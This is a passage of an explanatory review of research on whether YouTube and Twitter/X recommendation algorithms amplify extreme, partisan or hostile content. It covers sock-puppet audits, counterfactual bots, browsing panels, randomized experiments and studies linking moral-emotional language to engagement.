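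According to the rabbit-hole hypothesis, YouTube's recommendations match a viewer's existing leanings and become more extreme as she keeps watching. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish this from the weaker idea of a filter bubble, in which recommendations only match those leanings.

Tufekci's account, like reallyeli's simpler explanation, doesn't depend on Russell's premise about predictability. Researchers had to find out whether YouTube led viewers to extreme videos before asking why it would.

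### Comment trails and crawls

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues looked for signs of radicalization in 72 million comments on 349 channels. They compared large media outlets with three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" (IDW) discusses subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The Alt-lite flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the Alt-right supports fringe ideas such as a white ethnostate.

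About 1.25 million people commented only on IDW or Alt-lite videos in 2017. Of those the researchers could still track in 2018, about 12 percent, or more than 60,000 people, commented on at least one Alt-right video. Among people who had commented only on media channels, the figure was about 5 percent. Roughly 40 percent of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had commented only on IDW or Alt-lite videos in some earlier period.

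These people clearly moved toward the Alt-right, but their comments don't show why. IDW and Alt-lite channels had far larger audiences than Alt-right ones, so someone who already held far-right views would probably have found the bigger channels first. The analysis also doesn't count people who moved away from the Alt-right. Some commenters may have been disagreeing with the videos.

To examine the algorithm itself, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who follows five of them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated viewer reached an Alt-right channel about once in 25 tries by following YouTube's lists of related channels, but only about once in 2,000 tries by following recommended videos. Even the lower rate is an overestimate, because the simulation ignored recommendations to channels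 outside the study, which made up more than three-quarters of the total. So the video recommender of mid-2019 seems unlikely to have led most of the 60,000 to Alt-right channels, unless it treated real viewers very differently.

The crawl had no viewing history for YouTube to respond to, which may have affected its results. Using the same kind of data, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) drew a much bolder conclusion in *Algorithmic Extremism*, that the algorithm "actively discourages" visits to extremist content and favors mainstream media and cable news. They had sorted nearly 800 political channels into categories and traced the recommendations between them. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Ledwich accused the New York Times and its reporter Kevin Roose of spreading a myth.

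Critics objected at once. Narayanan told Quartz that the study's design rested on a flawed premise (*It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization*). In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann rewrote the paper's abstract so that its claims covered only new YouTube users with no viewing history. This is a serious limitation, because the algorithm is supposed to create rabbit holes by responding to what someone has already watched.

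### Automated accounts with a history

Researchers can simulate a watch history with "sock puppets", automated accounts that watch a chosen set of videos before recording what YouTube recommends. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. An early version of the paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, came out in March 2022, so the audit probably describes YouTube in 2021 or early 2022.

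Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers scored a video from −1 to +1 by checking whether the people who tweeted it followed mostly left-wing or mostly right-wing public figures. After this training, the researchers recorded each account's homepage and then followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

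The homepages matched the accounts' politics. The first recommendation was very right for 65.5 percent of the very-right accounts and very left for 58 percent of the very-left ones. Along the trail, the share of very-right videos shown to very-right accounts grew by 37 percent, while very-left accounts saw no similar growth in very-left videos. The average score of these videos changed little, from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. The averages are less informative than the share because they include only videos already in the outermost category, which left them little room to move.

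Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against a list of 4,150 "problematic" channels. These channels made up 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth, after which the share fell somewhat. About 36 percent of accounts received at least one such recommendation, and those accounts received roughly 2.5 each on average, or about 90,000 in total. The list is broad, covering QAnon and white identitarian channels but also socialists, religious conservatives and the whole Intellectual Dark Web, which in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' data includes the podcaster Joe Rogan.

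A sock puppet accepts every recommendation, which almost no real user does. The audit therefore shows where the up-next list leads, but not whether people would have watched milder or more extreme videos without it.

### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to answer that question. They started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. From these they chose 125 histories of 120 videos each, 93 of which came from a group with heavy far-right viewing. That group made up only about 1 percent of all histories, so a random sample would have contained very few of them. The bots ran in early 2023, as follows:

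1. Four logged-in bots watch the first 60 videos of one person's history. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
2. The control bot watches the 60 videos that the person really watched next.
3. The other three bots ignore the person's choices. One always takes the top "up next" video, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers score the videos' partisanship and subtract each rule-following bot's average from the control bot's.

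On this study's scale, the average video scores 0 and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. Suppose, as an invented example, that the videos a viewer actually watched average 0.20 and those the up-next bot watched average 0.12. An ordinary audit would measure only the bot's 0.12, which would correctly show that YouTube was recommending right-wing videos. Comparing the two averages also shows that the viewer's own choices were 0.08 further to the right.

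Bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real viewers did. The gap was small for centrists and grew with far-right viewing. Under the up-next rule, each far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the gap, so 20 of them would add 0.06, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. Bots that picked at random from the homepage watched the least partisan videos. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

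Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when someone loses interest in the far right. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Far-right videos had practically disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, however long the earlier history was. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after a longer far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

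The paper calls the gap between the control bot and the others the user's "preference", which is a little misleading because the real viewers also saw YouTube's recommendations and followed some of them. The experiment therefore compares people who choose among recommendations, searches and links with a bot that takes whatever is recommended. It also treats people's tastes in 2021 and 2022 as given. If years of recommendations had led someone to like far-right videos, the method would attribute those videos to her own preference. Bots have no tastes for a recommender to change, so the experiment can't detect the preference shift in Russell's claim.

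This evidence does count against a simpler version of the rabbit hole idea, in which the recommender keeps offering heavy viewers more extreme videos than they would choose themselves. The main limitations are that the panel left out phones and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

### What people watched

An earlier study by Hosseinmardi and others, published in 2021, followed real users' desktop browsing from January 2016 to December 2019. Its preprint, *Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube*, described a small but growing "echo chamber" of far-right viewers. The published version described that audience as small and stable, and found the growth in "anti-woke" channels instead. On average, people didn't watch more radical content over time or as a session went on, and those who watched it on YouTube tended to read similar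 material elsewhere. But browsing records contain only what people opened, not the recommendations they saw and ignored.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) filled this gap with a browser extension that recorded both. The study followed 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. It used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as David Duke's, and "alternative" ones, such as Joe Rogan's and Candace Owens's.

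Fifteen percent of participants watched at least one alternative video, and 6 percent watched at least one extremist video. About seven people, or 0.6 percent of participants, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. For alternative channels, 1.7 percent of participants accounted for the same share.

Most of the participants had answered survey questions in 2018 about hostility toward women and resentment of Black Americans. Hostility toward women strongly predicted what they watched two years later. The model predicts 0.4 minutes a week of alternative videos for someone with the lowest hostility score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. Resentment of Black Americans also predicted viewing, but not once the model took hostility toward women into account. The survey came before the viewing that the study recorded, but participants may already have been watching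 YouTube by then. Chen and colleagues point out that YouTube could have encouraged the resentment before 2018.

They then defined a rabbit hole by four conditions and counted how many video visits met them. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
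| The video's channel type was more extreme than that of the video before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Visits that met all four conditions and ended at an extremist channel were even rarer. They made up 0.002 percent of visits, and 1 percent of participants made at least one. That is about a dozen people, so the estimate is rough. But YouTube has over 250 million users in the United States, and 1 percent of them would be more than 2.5 million people in five months. Most of them presumably watched one extremist video and then stopped.

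Recommendations did more to show existing viewers further videos of the same kind. While someone watched an alternative video, 48 percent of the recommendations beside it were for other alternative videos. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news or ordinary entertainment. Subscribers to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93 percent of views of alternative videos and 85 percent of views of extremist ones. About half of all visits to either kind came from outside YouTube, only slightly more than for mainstream news.

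The last two conditions in the table make the test strict. If YouTube had led someone to an extremist channel in 2018 and they had then subscribed, they could not count as a rabbit-hole case in 2020.

### The 2019 policy change

In January 2019, YouTube said it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules but doesn't. By June it claimed that watch time from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation had fallen by 50 percent. In December it claimed a 70 percent drop, this time counting only recommendations from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody outside the company had checked either figure against data on people's behavior.

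Every audit described so far, including Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' crawl, collected its recommendations after the January announcement. The older records are comments and browsing histories, which don't include the recommendations people saw. Nobody can go back and audit YouTube as it was in 2018, so the later audits can't refute Tufekci's description of it. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) tracked recommendations over time. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people could still reach problematic videos, but YouTube recommended them less often.

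YouTube's own figures allow a rough guess about the earlier period. If the 70 percent drop applied to the visits in the last row of the table, they would have been about 3.3 times as common before the change, or 0.03 percent of visits instead of 0.01, which is still rare. The true figure for 2018 could be a good deal higher, because YouTube's "borderline content" is a different category from Chen and colleagues' channels, and the people who were easiest to draw in may already have subscribed by 2020. The claimed drop also implies that recommendations had been producing a substantial amount of borderline viewing before the change, though it doesn't show how that viewing affected people.

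### Randomized recommendations

Liu and colleagues got around the policy change by building a recommender more slanted than YouTube's. They made a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched an opening video and then chose from four recommendations, up to four times. In the slanted system, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, compared with two in the balanced system. The researchers recruited nearly 8,000 people for three experiments of this kind, one in 2021 and two in 2022.

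The slanted system changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. It raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share among those conservatives chose by 12 points. Nearly all the estimated effects on policy views were indistinguishable from zero, in experiments that could reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the experiment. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where the slanted system moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Affective polarization showed no consistent change.

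The null results are more believable because the same surveys did detect persuasion by video. Moderates who got the slanted system ended up with slightly different opinions depending on whether their first video was liberal or conservative. The choice of recommender made less difference than the choice of first video.

A fourth experiment, in 2024, directly tested whether watching increasingly extreme videos changes people's opinions. Liu and colleagues assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. They detected no difference in how the two kinds of sequence affected opinions. In their data, YouTube's real recommendations didn't become more extreme, and the videos recommended after extreme ones were slightly more moderate.

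A recommender can gain or lose viewing time by slanting its recommendations. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video spent 7.3 minutes longer on the site when the recommendations were slanted. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video spent 4.9 minutes less. Both effects are large relative to the average session of 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues suspect that the "moderates" leaned somewhat liberal and disliked getting more conservative videos. If so, a system that maximized watch time would learn to match videos to the slant people already preferred, and would lose viewers by pushing everyone toward one side.

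Participants answered the final questions right after watching, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of months or years of exposure. A small shift like 0.03 would matter a great deal if it lasted and added up over many evenings. Liu and colleagues also can't rule out strong effects on a small, susceptible group, such as the people who accounted for Chen and colleagues' viewing figures. Liu and colleagues describe a longer experiment by Haroon and others, with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, that made participants' news viewing more balanced but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

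### Short videos

Short-video feeds give the viewer less choice because the next video plays automatically. The evidence on these feeds is more limited, and the findings conflict.

Tubefilter's trade-press report *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) describes an audit led by Mert Can Cakmak of the University of Arkansas at Little Rock. The researchers classified 685,842 videos and followed the recommendations that came after political videos. Those recommendations tended to shift away from politics and toward ordinary entertainment.

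*Normalizing toxicity* (2025) reports the opposite kind of drift. Its researchers created four model users, based partly on themes such as loneliness, and tracked the videos on their "For You" pages, TikTok's main feed. Over five days, misogynistic videos rose from 13 to 56 percent of the content. Early videos sympathized with lonely men or offered advice on self-improvement, while later ones were angrier and blamed women. This is the closest match to Tufekci's story in any of these audits. But the study had only four model users, and for two of them softer videos began to replace the openly misogynistic ones after the fifth day. The feed could also have been matching the interests that the researchers had given these users. A comparison with what real young men with the same interests choose to watch, as in the counterfactual-bot experiment, would help to show whether the feed was following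 those interests or pushing users toward more extreme videos.

### Where the designs agree and clash

Once an account or a person has a political viewing history, YouTube recommends more videos with similar politics, especially on the homepage. No type of study found a large or steady increase in how extreme YouTube's recommendations were after 2019. The studies of real viewers found that extremist videos had a small audience, and that much of it arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites.

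Researchers disagree about whether recommendations amplify extreme content. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* compared YouTube, Reddit and the far-right-friendly network Gab, using accounts with a history, and found that only YouTube promoted extreme content. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) concluded from 23 studies that YouTube's recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". But Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the recommender makes what people watch more moderate.

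Much of this conflict arises because the studies used different baselines. Haroon and colleagues compared the tenth recommendation with the first, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with a real person's choices. An up-next trail could contain twice as many conspiracy videos at step ten as at step one and still contain far fewer than a committed conspiracy theorist would pick for himself. The same trail could lead a moderate viewer, who never looks for such videos, to more extreme ones than he would choose. That would fit the sock-puppet results, in which about a third of centrist accounts encountered a channel on the problematic list.

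The results also depend on how channels are labeled. Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for 22 percent of the time that Chen and colleagues' participants spent on alternative channels, so anyone who considers his channel harmless has reason to discount the figures for that category.

The studies also conflict over political direction. Ledwich and Zaitsev found that recommendations favored left-leaning and neutral channels, while Haroon and colleagues found that they leaned right, even on the homepages of accounts that had watched equal amounts of very-left and very-right video. Both could be correct, since Ledwich and Zaitsev's result is for viewers with no history in 2019, while Haroon and colleagues' is for trained accounts a few years later.

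All of these designs treat the supply of videos as fixed. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) argues that extremism also depends on what platforms encourage people to produce. European political parties complained of this kind of pressure on Facebook. If similar pressure made a YouTube channel angrier, an audit that sorts channels into fixed categories would miss the change.

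## Twitter and X audits: what the ranked feed amplifies

Twitter already had a baseline for comparison, whereas YouTube's auditors had to build one from bots and browsing records. When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of accounts on the chronological feed that everyone had used until then. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts to find out whose tweets the ranking favored. The researchers were Twitter employees or consultants.

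### The amplification ratio

The comparison group was a random 4 percent of accounts with the ranked feed, so it was four times as large as the control group. A tweet counts as seen if at least half of it stays on the screen for half a second. Take a set of tweets, such as everything a party's legislators post in a day. Let R be the number of people in the ranked group who see at least one of them, and C the number in the control group. Apart from a small correction that matters only for tiny audiences, the amplification ratio is

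(R / 4C − 1) × 100 percent.

If 10,000 people in the control group see a party's tweets one day, equal reach would mean 40,000 in the ranked group. If 80,000 see them there, the ratio is 100 percent, and someone with a ranked feed is twice as likely to see the party's tweets. If only 30,000 see them, the ratio is −25 percent. The ratio is based on the number of people reached, not the number of views, so it is the same whether the party's tweets fill someone's feed or appear once.

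Huszár and colleagues compared how many people legislators' tweets reached through ranked and chronological feeds in seven countries from April to mid-August 2020. Every major party reached more people through ranked feeds, and some reached more than three times as many. One likely reason is that ranked feeds include some tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow.

In six of the seven countries, the ranked feed amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals, and in Britain, where it was 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. The United States, Japan, France and Spain showed the same pattern, while in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Being in government doesn't explain the advantage, since the Conservatives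 were in power in Britain and in opposition in Canada.

When the researchers looked at politicians individually, they found no significant link between party and amplification. A party can still be amplified more as a group if its politicians' audiences overlap less. Suppose the left and right each have two politicians. In chronological feeds each politician reaches 100 people, with no overlap, and in ranked feeds, after adjusting for group size, each reaches 200. Every politician's amplification ratio is then 100 percent. If the left-wing pair share some of their new audience and together reach only 300 people, their party's ratio is 50 percent, while a right-wing pair who reach 400 different people give their party a ratio of 100 percent. So the right's advantage doesn't have to mean that the software gave higher scores to each right-wing politician's tweets.

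### Right-wing parties and extreme parties

Favoring the right is different from favoring extremes. A feed that doubled the reach of both the far left and the far right would make political reading more extreme without favoring either side. If a feed instead favored a center-right party over all others, it would help one side but would not make political reading more extreme. Russell's claim is about extremity, so the Conservatives' advantage in Canada is not evidence for it.

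Huszár and colleagues tested whether the ranked feed favored extreme parties by comparing how much it amplified far-left and far-right parties with how much it amplified moderate parties in the same country. The far-left and far-right parties included Vox in Spain, Die Linke and the AfD in Germany, and La France Insoumise and the National Rally in France. The feed generally amplified these parties less than the moderate ones.

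The results for American news are more mixed. The researchers studied about 100 million tweets linking to news articles, using ratings of each outlet's political slant from two companies, AllSides and Ad Fontes. By AllSides's ratings, the ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. By Ad Fontes's ratings, the most left-wing outlets gained relatively little, at 10.5 percent, and neutral outlets gained less than the remaining groups. These effects are much smaller than those for politicians. A slanted outlet is also not necessarily extreme. Fox News gained more than other outlets in its category, while Breitbart, which both companies place furthest to the right, gained less than other outlets in its category.

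These figures probably understate the effect of ranking, because people in the control group also saw tweets that users with ranked feeds had passed on. A bigger limitation for Russell's claim is that party labels don't measure tone. A ranking that favored moderate parties could still promote their most hostile tweets.

### The same person's two feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked at tone directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who tended to be younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order,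 without knowing which feed each came from.

This design controls for whom people follow. Angry tweets might get a lot of engagement simply because people follow angry accounts, and earlier studies often couldn't rule that out. The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations of the chronological scores.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
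|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and contained more out-group hostility, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side and 0.08 better about their own. They also felt more of every emotion in the survey, including anger and happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test their feeds to see which versions bring people back.

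Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility toward a political out-group, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological feed. Most of this anger and hostility would therefore have been there without ranking.

The last row of the table shows the gap between engagement and stated preferences. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Participants liked its tweets slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, but they liked its political tweets less. Survey answers are an imperfect guide to what people want, since some may not admit that they enjoy conflict. Still, if engagement were a good measure of what people want to see, the ranked feed should have done better on political tweets than a feed that shows the newest first.

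### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The tweets in this feed expressed more happiness and less anger than those in the engagement-ranked feed, and they were less partisan and less hostile.

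However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility likewise came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed like this could be more of an echo chamber than the feed it replaced. A different tie-breaking rule might avoid that. When several tweets had the same score, favoring those without out-group hostility greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

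The researchers could rearrange only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had already picked. A platform could search its whole pool for civil tweets from the other side, and people might want to see those. The researchers also couldn't test how much time people would spend on such a feed, which matters a lot to a company that sells advertising.

### Values and replies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked about people's general values instead of individual posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users completed a survey based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. A browser extension collected their ranked "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed, and a language model labeled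 the values that each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

They compared these results with each person's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly reversed. The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well (0.30), but the values that the ranking amplified did not (−0.15). This could happen if, for example, someone who cares most about protecting nature follows accounts that mainly post about it, but the ranking favors those accounts' occasional posts about tradition.

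The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, as the first row of the table shows. The other rows are based on the posts that participants engaged with over the next 24 hours.

| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

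In a second sample, the value in the first row was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Part of this gap may have little to do with personalization, because the ranking gave the largest boost to posts about rule-following, security and tradition, which conservatives tend to rate highly, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the rest. People like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement. But if each reply counted as much as 27 likes, as in Twitter's 2023 ranking, and all other engagement were likes, replies would account for about two-thirds of the points. The system would then show people more of the kind of posts they argue with, and they would argue with those too.

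This explanation fits the data, but the study didn't test it by changing how the feed treats replies. It also rests on only about 65 replies, 6.8 percent of the 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the paper when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most of the engagement was likes and reposts, and these went mainly to posts that matched people's values.

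Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since supported the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait". He said that X began giving predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight in July 2026, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. According to Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), X's published weight for replies also fell from 13.5 to 5 in August. The current feed is therefore probably different from the one Epstein and colleagues studied in 2024.

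In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds according to values they chose. The order of posts in those feeds was unrelated to the order in their existing engagement-ranked feeds. A negative correlation would be a stronger result, but this too suggests that engagement is a poor guide to the values people want in their feeds.

None of this shows that ranking changed anyone's preferences. Someone who has always disliked a politician and always argued with his supporters would produce the same gap even if their tastes never changed. If a recommender had changed its users in the way Russell describes, there might even be no gap, because converts like Carroll and colleagues' Bob would say they were happy with their feeds. Over the years, ranking can also affect the chronological baseline, because people follow accounts they first saw in the ranked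 feed.

### After the change of ownership

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so both of these studies describe the platform under his ownership. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) audited the recommender during the 2022 American midterm elections, just before the platform's major changes. Ranking affected how partisan people's feeds were and how much low-quality information they contained, but these effects were small compared with the differences between people who followed left-leaning and right-leaning networks.

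Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalyzed Milli and colleagues' data to see which accounts gained exposure from ranking in February 2023. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Musk's tweets appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these people and in the ranked feeds of 179. Ranking increased the exposure of right-leaning accounts among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and reduced the exposure of news organizations such as the Associated Press and the New York Times.

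The right-leaning accounts' gain in exposure disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences, mainly how much conflict-stirring content an account posted and whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account. Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure. Accounts that posted more political content also lost exposure, so the ranking seems to have amplified conflict rather than political content in general.

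The feed could still have been politically biased despite the adjusted result. Musk interacted disproportionately with right-leaning accounts, so controlling for his attention removes one way the feed may have come to favor them. He may also have replied mostly to accounts that were already spreading widely.

A later audit also found a tilt to the right. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 automated accounts on X for six weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Thirty of them followed nobody, like a newly registered user, and X recommended mostly right-leaning political content to them.

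It is hard to tell how much of this began with Musk. Huszár and colleagues had already found a rightward tilt in 2020, and none of these studies applied the same measure before and after Musk bought Twitter. His prominence in the feed is easier to connect with his ownership, although more of Milli and colleagues' participants followed him than any other account.

### Opponents in the feed

Milli and colleagues' data poorly fit the simplest echo-chamber story, in which ranking shows people what they agree with and hides the rest. The reader's own side accounted for 48 percent of the political tweets in the chronological feed and 50 percent in the ranked feed, while the other side's share rose from 11 to 16 percent. In Efstratiou and colleagues' reanalysis, Democrats and Republicans had more accounts in common in their ranked feeds than in their chronological feeds, which showed accounts they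 had chosen themselves.

Other audits found more evidence of echo chambers. In Ye and colleagues' study, left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw more content from their own side, and less from the other, than politically balanced accounts did. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that ranking amplified far-left accounts by about 22 percent for far-left users who followed them, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 43 percent.

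The different designs may explain much of this conflict. Ye and colleagues' automated accounts never liked or replied to anything, so X had little information about them except whom they followed. If arguing with opponents makes people see more of them, an account that never argues won't show the effect. The crowdsourced audit's figure covers only accounts that users already followed, whereas Milli and colleagues' ranked feeds also included tweets from accounts that users didn't follow. A feed could therefore favor like-minded accounts among those a person follows while also showing tweets from opponents the person doesn't follow.

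Showing people their opponents' posts resembles the provocation in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, but the simulated recommender gave up clicks while provoking people. On X, a post that angers someone can immediately draw a reply, which counts heavily in the ranking, so a ranker optimizing only for immediate engagement would show the post even if it didn't change what that person wanted later. Hostile posts may harden people's views over time, but a single round of ratings can't detect that. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, looked for such changes by randomly assigning people to one feed or the other for seven weeks.

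## Hostility and outrage: what earns engagement and what posters learn

Twitter's ranked feed showed people angrier and more hostile tweets than the chronological feed did. A myopic ranker would do this if hostile posts got more likes, replies and shares. Researchers have looked for such a link by counting words in millions of posts. One team hid hostile posts to test whether people then used the platforms less. If hostile posts do get more engagement, posters may learn to write more of them. That would change users, though not quite in the way Russell described.

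### Moral-emotional words

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used an existing list of moral words and another of emotional words, and focused mainly on the 159 words that appeared on both, such as "hate". They predicted each tweet's retweet count from the number of words of each kind, using a negative binomial regression, which suits very uneven counts. The model controlled for the author's follower count and verified status, and for any links or images in the tweet.

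In tweets about gun control, each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19 percent more retweets. The figure was 17 percent for same-sex marriage and 24 percent for climate change. These increases compound, so at the average of 20 percent, if a tweet with no such words would get 10 retweets, the model predicts 12 for a similar tweet with one such word and 14.4 for a similar tweet with two. Words that were only moral or only emotional had smaller effects or none.

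This isn't quite evidence that outrage spreads. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92 percent more retweets, and each negative one with 13 percent fewer. Anger was associated with more sharing of tweets about climate change but less of tweets about same-sex marriage.

In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced these results from the original data, then tried the same method on six other sets of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two sets, the tweets about Covid-19 and those about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Covid-19 result disappeared once they added the original study's controls. In tweets about #MeToo, each moral-emotional word was associated with 9 percent less sharing.

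They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that the letters X, Y and Z make tweets spread. The number of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six data sets, and in five of the six it predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words alone. One possible explanation is that longer tweets contain more letters of every kind and also get shared more. Longer tweets also have more room for moral-emotional words, and the original study didn't control for length. Burton and colleagues allow that moral language may help messages spread, but they argue that a correlation in a huge, noisy data set is weak evidence for it, because the result can depend on which controls researchers choose and how they treat the few tweets that go viral.

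Two of the original five researchers, William Brady and Jay Van Bavel, replied with two new co-authors. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), they repeated the study on 849,266 messages, with an analysis plan registered in advance, and found 15 percent more sharing per word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12 percent (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 19). This largely answers the complaint that the pattern doesn't replicate, but it doesn't show that the words cause the sharing, because pooling correlations can't remove a bias they all have in common.

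Experiments provide better evidence on that point. In five experiments with a total of 2,498 people, Brady and Van Bavel found that adding moral-emotional language to political messages made people more willing to share them (*Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*). What people say they would share may differ from what they do share.

### Posts about the other side

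The link with engagement is stronger for posts about political opponents. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets from American news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. They counted words that referred to each side, mainly politicians' names and labels such as "leftist". The table shows the average change in shares or retweets for each additional word of this kind.

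| Type of word | Change in shares per word |
|---|---|
| Refers to the other side | +67% |
| Refers to the author's own side | +5% (not statistically significant) |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

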